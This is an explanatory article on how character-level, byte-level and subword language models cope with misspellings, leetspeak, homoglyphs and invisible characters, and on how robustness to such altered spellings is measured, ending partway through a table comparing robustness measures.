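# Robustness of character-level text models to character substitutions and obfuscated spelling

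## What is a character-level model, and what counts as an altered spelling?

A character-level model is a neural network that takes in text one character at a time, with every letter, digit, punctuation mark and space as a separate unit of input. A byte-level model takes in the bytes that a computer uses to store those characters. Most large language models are subword models. A separate program, the tokenizer, first splits their input into frequent strings of letters called subwords. The choice of unit determines how a misspelling changes the model's input. Typing "imp0rtant" for "important" changes only one of the nine units in a character-level model's input, so it seems that such a model should cope about as easily as a human reader does, though experiments are needed to show whether it does.

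### Words, subwords, characters, bytes

A neural network computes with numbers, so software must first cut a text into units and give each unit a number. Here is one sentence cut in four ways. The subword row shows one plausible cut, since the pieces depend on the tokenizer.

| Unit | "Zoë has a doghouse" as input | Number of units |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Zoë · has · a · doghouse | 4 |
| Subwords | Zoë · has · a · dog · house | 5 |
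| Characters | Z · o · ë · ␣ · h · a · s · ␣ · a · ␣ · d · o · g · h · o · u · s · e | 18 |
| Bytes | 90 · 111 · 195 · 171 · 32 · 104 · 97 · 115 · 32 · 97 · 32 · 100 · 111 · 103 · 104 · 111 · 117 · 115 · 101 | 19 |

For a long time, most language software worked with whole words from a fixed list. *Between words and characters*, a survey by Mielke, Alyafeai and colleagues (2021), describes how the software usually replaced every word outside the list with a single symbol, UNK, for "unknown". If "doghouse" is missing from the list, the model receives the same symbol for it, for any misspelling of it, and for every other missing word.

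Subwords avoid this problem. *ByT5* (Xue, Barua and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "doghouse", which a subword tokenizer can split into "dog" and "house" even if the whole word is not in its vocabulary. The best-known way of choosing the pieces, byte-pair encoding (BPE), began as a compression algorithm. It starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a training text, joins the pair into a new unit, and repeats. In the text "hug hug hug bug", the pair u–g occurs four times and becomes "ug"; then h–ug, which occurs three times, becomes "hug". The tokenizer applies the same merges to new text in the same order. With these two merges, it turns "hug" into one unit and "bug" into two, while "hvg" stays in three pieces because neither merge applies. A typo can therefore replace all the pieces of a word at once, which Xue and colleagues count among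 the drawbacks of subwords.

Single characters need no merging, but there are many of them. Unicode, the standard that gives each character in the world's scripts a number called its code point, listed 143,859 characters in version 13.0. Most of them never appear in a given training text, so a character-level model can encounter unknown units just as a word-level model does. Using bytes avoids this problem because the usual encoding, UTF-8, writes each character as one to four bytes, and a byte has only 256 possible values. Unaccented Latin letters take one byte, ë takes two, and most Chinese characters take three. Mielke and colleagues argue that a byte-level model still has a tokenizer, because UTF-8 is itself a fixed way of splitting text. They note that a standards body designed it for coverage, without linguistic aims, and that it makes the same content much longer in some scripts than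 in others.

GPT-2 and the many later models that use "byte-level BPE" are subword models, despite the method's name. BPE starts from bytes but merges them into longer pieces, which the model receives as input.

Text split into characters or bytes makes a longer input than the same text split into subwords. In ByT5's multilingual training text, Xue and colleagues counted an average of 4.1 bytes per subword, ranging from 2.5 in Maltese to 9.0 in Khmer. Longer inputs require more computation, and many of the differences between model designs come from attempts to limit it.

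### The main designs

In *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015) treated text as a raw signal. Their convolutional network slides small windows of weights along the characters, seven characters wide in the first layer, and later layers combine the matches to classify the text, for example by news topic. Its alphabet has 70 characters. Spaces and characters outside the alphabet are both encoded as a row of zeros, so the network would receive the same input for a Cyrillic о inside an English word as for a space. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun give as a reason for the design that such a network might learn misspellings naturally, but they don't report this as a result. *Character-Aware Neural Language Models* (2015) describes a hybrid, in which a convolution over the letters of each word produces a vector for that word and a word-level network processes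 those vectors.

A recurrent character model processes text one character at a time, updating a list of numbers that summarizes the text so far. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015), the network uses this summary at every step to assign a probability to each possible next character. Earlier models of this type did slightly worse than word-level ones, according to *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013), but they could produce words and strings that were not in any word list.

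In a Transformer, each position can draw directly on other positions through a mechanism called attention. To build ByT5, a plain byte-level Transformer, Xue and colleagues took the design of an existing multilingual subword model, removed the vocabulary, fed in raw UTF-8 bytes and changed little else. In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) converted an already trained model with 27 billion parameters by cutting its vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384 and training it further. The model kept most of its ability, but text is longer in bytes than in subwords, and it wrote Chinese at about a quarter of the original speed. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that their byte-level Transformers predicted text better than subword ones with the same number of parameters, but worse than subword ones trained with the same amount of computation.

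**Models that group bytes into chunks.** Here a small network processes every byte, a large one works on groups of bytes (usually called patches), and another small one turns the output back into bytes. Zheng, Bashlovkina and colleagues (2026), in *Scratchpad Patching*, distinguish four ways of drawing the boundaries:

- After a fixed number of bytes, as with the groups of four in *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026).
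- At spaces and similar characters.
- Wherever the next byte is hard to predict. Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, use a small auxiliary model to find these places. After a question about who composed *The Magic Flute*, the M of "Mozart" is hard to predict and the other five letters are easy.
- Wherever a component inside the network puts them. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, train this component together with the rest of their model, H-Net. Its chunks average 4.5 to 5 bytes, close to the length of a subword.

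*Bolmo* (2025) converts an already trained subword model into one that uses chunking. All of these still count as byte-level models because they take single bytes as input.

### Altered spellings and edit distance

Clean text is text in standard spelling with no deliberate alterations. An altered spelling is any changed form of a word that a reader can still recognise. Changing "cat" to "cot" doesn't count, because a reader would see a different word and not recognise the original.

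The usual measure of the size of a change is edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. The textbook chapter *Words and Tokens* introduces it as a measure of how similar two strings are. The distance from "important" to "imp0rt@nt" is 2, because 0 replaces o and @ replaces a. The distance from "school" to "skool" is also 2, because k replaces c and the h is deleted.

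For longer strings a program fills in a grid. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of one string and the first j of the other, with D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j. Then

D(i, j) = min { D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c }

where c is 0 if the two characters at those positions match and 1 if they differ. The terms stand for a deletion, an insertion, and a substitution or no change. The last cell of the grid holds the distance.

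The table applies this to one word and nine ways of altering it.

| How it is made | "school" becomes | Edit distance in characters | Length in bytes (originally 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | sch0ol | 1 | 6 |
| Insertion | schopol | 1 | 7 |
| Deletion | schol | 1 | 5 |
| Swap of neighbours | shcool | 2 | 6 |
| Repetition | schoooool | 3 | 9 |
| Spacing | s c h o o l | 5 | 11 |
| Case | ScHoOl | 3 | 6 |
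| Homoglyph | schоol (first о Cyrillic) | 1 | 7 |
| Phonetic respelling | skool | 2 | 5 |

The rows in the table overlap. A repetition is a run of insertions, and a change of case is a substitution because computers store capital and lowercase letters as different characters. Researchers usually generate altered spellings by rule, and all the changes that one rule makes, such as keyboard slips or look-alike symbols, form a family of alterations. Edit distance is a poor guide to legibility. The spaced-out version has the largest distance in the table but is easy to read. A swap counts as two edits although the typist made one mistake, so some programs use a variant, Damerau–Levenshtein distance, that counts it as one.

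A homoglyph is a character that looks the same as another but has a different code point. Latin o is U+006F, which UTF-8 stores as the single byte 111. Cyrillic о looks identical in most typefaces, but it is U+043E and takes two bytes, 208 and 190. Replacing the Latin letter with the Cyrillic one changes one unit of a character-level model's input. In a byte-level model's input, it changes one byte and adds another, which is an edit distance of 2, and moves all the following bytes one position later.

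People and machines alter spellings for different reasons. Some alterations are slips, such as typing "schpol" by hitting the key next to o. Others are errors by learners who don't know the standard form. Scanning software misreads print, for example by reading m as rn or the letter O as zero. Many early typewriters had no keys for 1 and 0, so typists used l and O, and some kept the habit on computers. These substitutes are homoglyphs, or nearly so, but the typists weren't trying to disguise anything. Writers also stretch words for emphasis, put digits in stage names, as the musician Deadmau5 did, or alter words to get them past a filter. An obfuscated spelling is one chosen so that people recognise the word and software does not. "Sch0ol" could be a scanning error, a joke or an evasion, and a model receives the same six characters in each case. Across many examples, however, the misspellings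 that people invent may well differ from those that a rule generates.

### Leetspeak, word filters and algospeak

Deliberate respelling is older than any of these models. Leetspeak, or leet (often written 1337), developed in the 1980s on bulletin board systems, the dial-up forums that preceded the web. Its name comes from "elite", a status that gave users access to file folders, games and special chat rooms. One theory is that users devised it to get past the text filters that some operators used to discourage talk of hacking. It mainly replaces letters with digits or symbols of a similar shape, as in "h4x0r" for "hacker" or "n00b" for "noob", a newcomer. There is no official table of substitutions, and writers can use any that readers can make out.

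That freedom makes it difficult to filter words. The simplest filter is a script that deletes or overwrites listed strings in each post. If a forum bans "ham", an exact search damages "hamster" and misses "h4m" and "h.a.m". Ignoring spaces and punctuation catches "h.a.m" but also finds "ham" inside "with a map". Listing the known substitutions helps for a while, but the list grows quickly. If each letter of "school" has only two look-alikes, the word has 3⁶ = 729 spellings.

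Users respelled words to get past each filter, and operators extended their filters to catch the popular respellings. Users have the easier task, because they need only one spelling that gets through, while operators have to block every variant without blocking ordinary words. Users later turned to Cyrillic homoglyphs and to the soft hyphen, a normally invisible character that marks where a word may break at the end of a line. Some operators stopped trying to catch every variant and made evading the filter an offence.

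On social media, wording used to get round moderation is called algospeak, a term that appears to date from 2021. The scale of this moderation is new. TikTok reported removing 150 million videos between July and September 2024, 120 million of them flagged by automated systems. Users often cannot tell what these systems flag, so they also guard against rules that may not exist. In a 2022 poll, nearly a third of American social media users reported using emojis or alternative phrases to get round moderation. Some algospeak is altered spelling of the older kind, such as digits for letters or "blink in lio" for "link in bio". Some instead uses a different word, such as "panini" for "pandemic". Readers cannot work out the original word from the letters and have to know the code already, so this kind does not count as an altered spelling.

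## What changes for the model when the spelling changes?

Clean text contains very few spellings like "imp0rtant", so training on it does little to fit a model to them. The model's output for such a spelling depends on what the altered input still shares with the clean one after the text is split into units, and the amount shared differs a good deal between characters and subwords.

### The shift from clean to altered text

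Let x be a clean text and y its label, meaning the answer a model should give, such as the topic of a news story. Training examples come from a distribution P₀(x, y), and training adjusts the model f so that its average loss ℓ on them is small. At test time some process changes the spelling. Write q(x′ | x) for the probability that it turns x into x′. The model now receives x′, while the right answer is still y. The two averages are

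training loss = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ], with (x, y) from P₀

test loss = E[ ℓ(f(x′), y) ], with (x, y) from P₀ and x′ from q(x′ | x)

and the test inputs follow a new distribution, P̃(x′) = Σₓ P₀(x) q(x′ | x). *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) calls a change in the inputs a covariate shift, as opposed to a change in how often each label occurs, and treats deliberate attacks as one case of it.

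The simplest q replaces each character, independently and with probability ε, by one of the other m − 1 characters in an alphabet of m. If x and x′ both have n characters and differ in d places, then

q(x′ | x) = (ε / (m − 1))ᵈ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ᵈ

If each character is replaced with probability ε = 0.1, the word "important" stays unchanged with probability 0.9⁹, or about 39%. Most of the altered versions are strings such as "impqrtant", which nobody would choose as a disguise. Someone trying to get past a filter produces a very different distribution q, with nearly all of its probability on a few readable spellings.

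If the training distribution P₀ gives a spelling zero probability, the training loss has no term for it. Two models can therefore have the same loss on clean text and give opposite answers to "imp0rtant". A model may still answer correctly if it relies on features that "important" and "imp0rtant" share, but the training objective doesn't require it to.

The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes robustness as the degree to which a model's output stays "stable or correct" under such changes. A stable output can still be incorrect, because a model can give the same wrong answer to the original text x and the altered text x′. Detecting that error requires comparing the output with the correct answer y.

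### When the label does not survive

Keeping y fixed assumes that the alteration doesn't change the correct label, but sometimes it does. Substituting one character turns "not worth seeing" into "now worth seeing", and a model that changes its prediction from negative to positive is correct. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) cites a check of existing methods for altering text, in which a significant portion of the altered texts had lost their original label or caused human raters to disagree. Errors on such examples partly reflect the alteration method.

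A different problem arises when two words merge into one spelling. If someone shuffles the inner letters of "from", the result may be "form", and the letters alone no longer determine the word. The surrounding text c may still do so. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the writer meant w, given the altered form w′, is

P(w | w′, c) ∝ P(w | c) · q(w′ | w)

A random shuffle turns "from" and "form" into "form" equally often, so a model can only use context to tell which word was meant. When both words are likely in context, even a perfect model will sometimes be wrong.

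"Typoglycemia" is a popular name for people's ability to read words whose inner letters are out of order. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) measured how often different English words become identical when the order of their inner letters is ignored. They alphabetically sorted the inner letters of each of the 1,094,782 distinct words in the British National Corpus, so that all scrambles of a word became one string. Only 1,372 words, about 0.12%, then shared a form with another word. Sorting the first and last letters too raised this to 13,904 words, or 1.27%.

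Those percentages understate the problem because they count each distinct word once, and the colliding words include common ones such as "from", "could" and "there". The researchers tested whether BERT, a subword model trained to fill in missing words, could use context to tell colliding words apart. They hid the colliding word in each sentence and compared BERT's scores for the candidates, using about 2.55 million test items for inner-letter sorting and 36.2 million for full sorting. BERT scored the correct word highest in 96.58% of cases after inner-letter sorting and 97.01% after full sorting. It did badly on words with similar uses or rare spellings. When the answer was "spectre", for example, BERT scored it above "sceptre" only 39% of the time. The test shows that context can distinguish colliding words when the rest of the sentence is spelled normally, but fully scrambled text gives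 a reader less context to use.

Sperduti and Moreo also trained three small BERT models from scratch on Wikipedia, one on clean text and two on sorted text. On GLUE, a collection of English comprehension tasks, the clean model averaged 0.712, the inner-sorted one 0.675 and the fully sorted one 0.694. With four times as many training steps, the inner-sorted model reached 0.709, while the fully sorted one stayed at 0.694. The clean model had no extra training, so this comparison somewhat favors the sorted models. A sorted word is simply a new word to a subword model, so the results show how much information survives sorting but don't show whether a model can read letters. Most of the information evidently survives, so ambiguity can explain only a small part of the failure when a model trained on clean text fails on scrambled text.

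### Broken letter patterns

A character-level model has to build words from short letter patterns, and one wrong character changes every pattern that contains it. For a model that looks at three letters at a time, "important" contains seven patterns: imp, mpo, por, ort, rta, tan and ant.

| Spelling | Edit distance | Original windows that remain |
|---|---|---|
| importantt | 1 | all 7 |
| imp0rtant | 1 | 4 (imp, rta, tan, ant) |
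| imprtant | 1 | 4 (imp, rta, tan, ant) |
| improtant | 2 | 3 (imp, tan, ant) |
| imp0rt@nt | 2 | 1 (imp) |

The two substitutions in "imp0rt@nt" break six of the word's seven three-letter windows, although seven of its nine letters are unchanged. A word of n letters has n − w + 1 windows of width w, and each substitution breaks at most w of them, so at least n − w + 1 − kw windows survive k substitutions. For "important", at least 4 windows survive one substitution and at least 1 survives two, so the symbols in "imp0rt@nt" are placed about as harmfully as possible. The scramble "ipmrotnat" leaves no window intact, yet many people can read it.

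Wider windows make this worse. The first layer of the 2015 convolutional classifier described earlier uses seven-character windows. "Important" contains three such windows, and all three include the letter o.

A spoiled window is not always a lost one, though, because convolutional networks don't look for exact matches. A filter adds up one weight for each character in its window,

s = b + Σⱼ W[j, cⱼ]

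where cⱼ is the character in place j and b is a constant. Replacing o by 0 changes the sum by W[j, 0] − W[j, o] and leaves the other terms alone, so a filter tuned to "por" may still respond weakly to "p0r". Much depends on W[j, 0], which training set using the places where zeros occur in clean text, mainly numbers. Many networks also discard negative sums, so a modest drop can silence a filter completely. Later layers then receive a combination of strong, weak and missing responses that clean words rarely produce. Recurrent models have no windows, but they carry the wrong character forward in their running summary of the text.

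### Characters that training hardly touched

A network usually represents each character by an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts whenever the character occurs. The digit 0 occurs in the training text, so its embedding is trained, but the embedding of a character that never occurs stays close to its random starting values. Many systems avoid this by listing only the most frequent characters and giving all others a shared "unknown" symbol. However, if the list includes every character in the training text, the unknown symbol is never trained either.

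Rosales Núñez, Wisniewski and Seddah (2021), in *Noisy UGC Translation at the Character Level*, found that this weakness can spoil the translation of a whole sentence. They trained French-to-English translation systems on film and television subtitles and tested them on social media posts, with no such posts in the training data. They used BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. On comments from Facebook, Twitter and a health forum, a character-level model scored 23.8 and a subword Transformer scored 27.5. On Reddit posts, they scored 25.7 and 28.3.

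The character-level model handled missing accents and stretched words somewhat better, but it had trouble with names, capitals and symbols. It translated "Flappy Bird", the name of a game, correctly, but turned "flappy bird" into "flappe bird". The reference translations of the social media comments contained 345 hashtags, but the character-level model wrote the # sign eight times and the Transformer wrote it 105 times. The two systems translated posts without unknown characters about equally well, but the character-level model did worse than the Transformer when unknown characters appeared.

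To isolate the cause, Rosales Núñez and colleagues trained the same kind of model to copy its input, a task that requires no translation. The training data was a million random strings drawn from 164 characters. The model scored 92.9 BLEU on new strings from the same characters, but 54.5 on strings from a wider set of 705 characters, where it also made errors on familiar characters. The researchers concluded that an unknown character distorts the model's representation of the entire input.

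Shortening the model's character list from 164 entries to 125 raised the scores to 95.8 and 63.7. This may have helped because the characters dropped from the list appeared as the unknown symbol during training, so the model learned to handle that symbol. In translation, cutting the usual list of 300 characters to 75 raised the score on a separate set of Reddit posts from 20.9 to 24.0, without hurting translation of subtitles. A three-point gain from one setting suggests that part of the weakness attributed to character-level models comes from how people configure them.

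Homoglyphs cause the same problem. A model's English training text may not contain the Cyrillic о, which looks like a Latin o. Byte-level models have no unknown units, but English training text has almost no examples of the two bytes of a Cyrillic о in the middle of an English word.

### How subword models re-cut the word

How much a typo changes a subword model's input depends on the tokenizer. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, found that tokenizers that keep whole words as single units tend to be less robust to typos and similar noise, because one changed character breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. Tokenizers with smaller pieces split the clean and altered spellings more consistently.

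*SuTRA* (2026) measures, for three Indian languages, how similarly a word is split before and after a small change. It divides the number of pieces the two versions share by the number of distinct pieces across both. If "doghouse" becomes dog·house and "doghuose" becomes dog·hu·ose, they share one of four pieces, for a score of 0.25. On 10,000 words per language, byte-pair encoding scored 0.39 in Hindi, 0.32 in Gujarati and 0.31 in Marathi. The changes included new word endings as well as typos, so these scores don't describe misspelling alone.

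The new pieces also bring new embeddings. An ordinary subword model looks up each piece in a table by its number, which carries no information about spelling. As Shravan (2026) notes in *Kronecker Embeddings*, "separate" and "seperate" therefore have essentially no connection at the input unless the misspelling was common in training. Shravan replaced the table with vectors computed from which byte stands in which position. Two strings of length L that differ in k positions then have a similarity of (L − k)/L, which is 7/8, or about 0.88, for this pair. This assumes that the tokenizer keeps each spelling in one piece, which it often doesn't. The change had a modest effect in a small language model. After a typo, the most likely next token stayed the same in 55.5% of 110 prompts, compared with 47.3% with an ordinary table, a difference of nine prompts.

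A typo in the input to a subword model moves the boundaries between pieces and also puts a wrong letter in the text. Researchers have separated these two effects by splitting text differently without changing any letters, for instance by feeding "cats" to a model as ca·ts.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested three models on 20 benchmarks with the text cut into different tokens than usual, and performance fell less than one might expect. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4% of its performance when the text was cut at random and 90.8% when it was cut into single characters. The weakest model, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, kept 73.1% and 62.0%. The tolerance appeared only after instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to answer requests. Earlier versions of the models often continued the re-cut text with garbled spelling, as if the prompt had contained mistakes.

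These models seem to cope by putting the word back together. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, gave subword models text as single characters and could read the original subwords off the models' internal states. Accuracy fell sharply when they erased this information in the early layers, and it also fell when they stopped the letters of a word from exchanging information through attention in those layers. Models vary a lot in how well they handle single-character input. On a set of easy science questions, Gemma-2-9B lost 3.5 percentage points and Llama-3.2-3B lost 35.8.

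A typo makes the original word harder for a model to recover than splitting the word does. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took words that Llama-2-7B normally receives as a single token and either split them or added a typo. The original word was recoverable in at least one layer for 93.2% of the split words, but for only 66% of those with typos. Changed token boundaries therefore can't account for all the harm typos cause.

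Moving token boundaries can, however, disrupt a model more than misspelling does. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) gave OLMo-2-7B several versions of programming problems and counted how often it produced a working program. It succeeded more often on prompts with typos than on prompts split into different tokens with every letter intact. This comparison depends on how heavily the researchers changed the token splits, and a long prompt offers many clues besides the spelling of any one word.

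### How quickly different models decline

In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) compared character noise with word noise. They tested nine sentence-embedding models, which map sentences with similar meanings to nearby vectors, and 18 large language models from nine families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They altered the input by replacing random characters, deleting random words, imitating keyboard slips, or imitating scanning errors. The share of characters or words affected, ε, ranged from 0 to 0.5.

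For the embedding models, the score ρ was the agreement between the model's similarity judgements and those of people. Tao and colleagues fitted it with the curve

ρ(ε) / ρ(0) = A·exp(−kε) + (1 − A)

Here k is how fast the score declines, and 1 − A is the share of the score that noise never removes. A was close to 1 for all nine models, so each curve falls towards zero and k alone describes it.

Under word deletion, the nine values of k lay between 1.41 and 1.57, close enough that one value would fit every model. Under random character replacement, they ranged from 5.68 to 8.70. The formula predicts that a model with k = 1.5 loses half its score when 46% of the words are missing, while a model with k = 8.7 loses half when 8% of the characters are wrong. The formula fits character replacement less well. At ε = 0.1, it predicts that 42% to 57% of the score remains, but the measured range was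 51% to 63%.

The language models showed a milder form of the same split. Tao and colleagues measured how far the noise shifted each model's probabilities for the next token. The spread between models was 2.0% of the mean for deleted words and 4.8% for replaced characters. Larger models were no more robust to character noise. The two largest, Qwen2.5 with 32 and 72 billion parameters, shifted by almost the same amount, and by more than any of the smaller models.

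Tao and colleagues attribute the difference between character replacement and word deletion to how the tokenizer splits the altered text. They counted the token edits needed to turn the clean sequence into the altered one, and character replacement caused 4 to 10 times as many as word deletion at the same rate. Part of that gap arises because the rates count different units. Deletion at 10% removes one word in ten, while character replacement at 10% alters about four in ten five-letter words (1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41). The gap per edit was smaller. One wrong character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while one missing word changed 1.0 to 1.7.

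The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much an altered word still helps these models. Suppose that every word with a wrong character contributed nothing, as if it had been deleted. At ε = 0.1, about 41% of five-letter words would be lost, and the word-deletion curve with k = 1.5 predicts that 54% of the score would remain, which is within the measured range of 51% to 63%. For most of the embedding models, misspelling a word therefore seems to have been almost as harmful as deleting it.

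Other evidence supports a large role for the tokenizer. The spread between embedding models under character noise was 14.2% overall, but only 5.6% and 8.6% within two groups of models that each share a tokenizer. When the researchers bunched the same number of wrong characters into blocks of 12, so that they hit fewer words, the spread fell from 14.3% to 5.6%. The tokenizer isn't the only factor, since two models built on BERT had k values of 7.21 and 8.70. A missing word also moved the sentence's vector about three times as far as a wrong character that disturbed the same number of tokens.

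The most direct test used CANINE, a Transformer that reads single characters, so a misspelling cannot change how its input is split. Tao and colleagues gave it the same further training as three subword models. At a character noise rate of 10%, CANINE kept 70% of its clean score, while the subword models kept 49% to 55%. All four kept 85% to 90% under word deletion. Character input clearly helped, though CANINE was the only character-level model in the comparison. It still lost 30% of its score without any change in tokenization, as one would expect if wrong characters also disrupt the patterns a model learned from clean text.

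Whether character noise is worse than word noise also depends on the measure. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared what GPT-2 wrote after clean and altered prompts, on a scale where 0 means identical text. Replacing characters at a rate of 5% gave a difference of 0.544, and replacing words at the same rate gave 0.205. They also measured the probability GPT-2 assigned to the altered text. Replacing characters lowered it more than replacing words at 5%, the two were nearly level at 30%, and replacing words lowered it more at 50%.

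Adding altered spellings to the training data helped in these experiments, as expected if the problem is a shortage of them. Tao and colleagues trained an embedding model on pairs of clean and character-noised sentences, which lowered k from 8.4 to 6.2 and raised the share of the score kept at a 10% noise rate from 52% to 59%. In language models, further training on character noise cut the average shift in next-token probabilities at that rate from 0.30 to 0.17. Training on text with deleted words also cut it to 0.17, though in a smaller set of models. This suggests that the benefit can carry over from one kind of noise to another.

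The effect on ordinary tasks was more mixed. The table gives accuracy in percent after standard training and after training with character noise.

| Model and task | Clean text | 10% of characters replaced | 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, news topics | 67 → 68 | 67 → 69 | 46 → 59 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, film-review sentiment | 90 → 87 | 79 → 77 | 57 → 62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, news topics | 76 → 72 | 76 → 73 | 61 → 66 |
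| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, film-review sentiment | 91 → 91 | 83 → 88 | 55 → 74 |

All four rows of the table show gains under heavy noise. Tao and colleagues describe accuracy on clean text as essentially unchanged, which is true of two rows, but the other two lost three or four points on clean text and did slightly worse at 10% noise. The same rule generated the training noise and the test noise, so the table shows what a model can learn about random replacement, but not how it would do on "imp0rt@nt", where a person picked the symbols.

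## How is robustness to altered spelling measured?

Researchers measure robustness by altering the spelling of questions in a test with known answers, then comparing a model's scores on the original and altered versions. The result depends heavily on the details of the method. For example, two papers can both describe their noise as "10%" even though one altered five times as many letters as the other.

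### Choosing the families and altering the items

A test should include the types of alterations the model will encounter in its intended use. A search engine mostly receives typing slips, while a content filter also receives look-alike symbols and dots between letters. In *From Hero to Zéroe*, Eger and Benz (2020) used research about reading to look for as many types as possible that people can still read, such as missing vowels, which people can often fill in.

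The evaluator then must decide which parts of each item to alter. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) put typos in the question but not in the prompt's instructions, so that garbled instructions could not cause a failure. They also left digits and number words alone, because changing a number in a maths problem changes its answer. They concede that this makes the noise slightly less realistic. For programming problems, Jain and colleagues put typos only in the written description, since a typo in the code could break the program.

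Every model should receive the same altered text. Chan and colleagues sampled 300 passages once and reused them for all models and all kinds of noise. If the alterations are random, redrawing them changes the score slightly. Tao and colleagues found that this moved their averages by less than 0.3%, but they averaged over more than 1,000 inputs. A small test needs several draws.

### Converting between scales of severity

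Some researchers set severity per character, some per word and some per text. If each character changes with probability ε, a word of L letters changes with probability

1 − (1 − ε)ᴸ

At ε = 0.1, this gives 41% for five-letter words, 27% for "the" and 65% for a ten-letter word, so a fixed character rate damages long words more often than short ones. The table shows the effect of several settings on a text of 100 five-letter words.

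| Setting | Edits | Words altered |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of characters | 50 | 41 |
| 10% of words, one edit each | 10 | 10 |
| One edit in every word | 100 | 100 |
| One edit per 20-word sentence | 5 | 5 |
| One added character after every letter | 500 | 100 |

Tao and colleagues used the percentage of characters altered, while Zhao and colleagues used the percentage of words altered, so "10%" means about five times as many edits in the first paper as in the second. Altering about 2.1% of characters would alter 10% of five-letter words.

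Eger and Benz's scale is harder to convert. Their setting p is the share of words to alter, and in some families it is also the probability of changing each letter within those words. Raising p from 0.2 to 0.8 therefore removes four times as many letters in the family that cuts off the last letter of a word, but replaces 16 times as many in the family that uses look-alike characters. Across all their families, damage rose roughly in line with edit distance, so a family may look more harmful partly because it changes more text.

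The kind of change also matters. At the lowest setting, p = 0.2, both families alter about 4% of the letters in five-letter words. Cutting off last letters lowered RoBERTa's score by about 10 points on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, while replacing letters with look-alikes lowered it by more than 40.

A rule may also change less text than its setting suggests. Phonetic respelling did the least damage in these tests, and Eger and Benz suspect this is because many of the respellings were identical to the original word. It is safer to report the share of words that changed and the average edit distance, both measured on the finished test items.

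### Checking that people can still read the result

If people can't read an altered question, a model's failure on it is weak evidence about the model's robustness. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, showed 20 people 30 altered texts each, with one to three changes per text. Most of the changes were to letters, and a few were to whole words, such as repeating a word. On average, the participants judged 94% of the texts understandable and unchanged in meaning. However, they saw the original next to each altered text, which makes a misspelling much easier to decipher. A stricter test would show people only the altered text and have them type out the original or answer the question.

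The same participants also judged texts with larger changes to words, such as deletions, synonyms and added negations. Only 39% of these kept both their meaning and their correct answer, and 49% no longer made sense. Changes to letters are evidently safer to generate automatically, at least in small numbers.

Zhao and colleagues asked people whether typos looked natural. Their generator, MulTypo, imitates slips on each language's keyboard layout and swaps neighbouring letters only if different hands type them. English readers judged 10 of its 15 sentences natural on average, compared with 4.8 for a generator that ignored the keyboard. MulTypo did better in every language tested except Arabic. Natural-looking typos are not necessarily legible, though, and readers can understand an obfuscated spelling such as "imp0rt@nt" even though it doesn't look like a typo.

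In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted invisible Unicode characters into school maths problems, so the problems looked the same on screen. The accuracy of one model, Qwen3-30B, fell from 95.6% to 57.5% with one invisible character after each visible one, and to 2.2% with three.

### Comparing the two versions item by item

The clean and altered versions of a test contain the same questions, so an evaluator can compare them in pairs. Suppose that a model answers 700 of 1,000 clean questions correctly and 600 of the altered ones. Behind this drop of 10 points there might be 120 answers that went from right to wrong and 20 that went from wrong to right. With b losses, g gains and n questions, the drop and its standard error are

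drop = (b − g) / n

standard error ≈ √( b + g − (b − g)²/n ) / n

In the example the standard error is 1.1 points, which gives a 95% interval of 7.8 to 12.2 points. Treating the two versions as unrelated tests would give a standard error of 2.1 points and an interval nearly twice as wide.

For more complicated scores, researchers often use the bootstrap. They draw questions at random from the test, with repeats allowed, until they have a new test of the same size. They calculate the score on thousands of such tests and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *TokSuite* uses 10,000. If a test contains several altered versions of one question, researchers should draw them together as a group, because a model that can't answer the question will probably fail on all of them.

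An average over families of alterations can be misleading even when its confidence interval is narrow. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) tested models on ReCode, a suite that alters programming prompts. A subword model's success rate fell from 32.9% to 14.9%, while a byte-level model's fell only from 26.2% to 18.7%. Separate results for each family show that the largest differences came from changes to whitespace and indentation, which few people would call misspellings.

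### Four measures, and how they disagree

Let A₀ be accuracy on the clean test, A₁ accuracy on the altered test, and c the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% on a four-choice test. The common measures are

altered accuracy = A₁

absolute drop = A₀ − A₁

relative drop = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀

retained performance = (A₁ − c) / (A₀ − c)

Here they are for two invented models on a four-choice test.

| | Model A | Model B | Which looks more robust |
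|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 85% | 40% | |
| Altered accuracy | 60% | 32% | A |
| Absolute drop | 25 points | 8 points | B |
| Relative drop | 29% | 20% | B |
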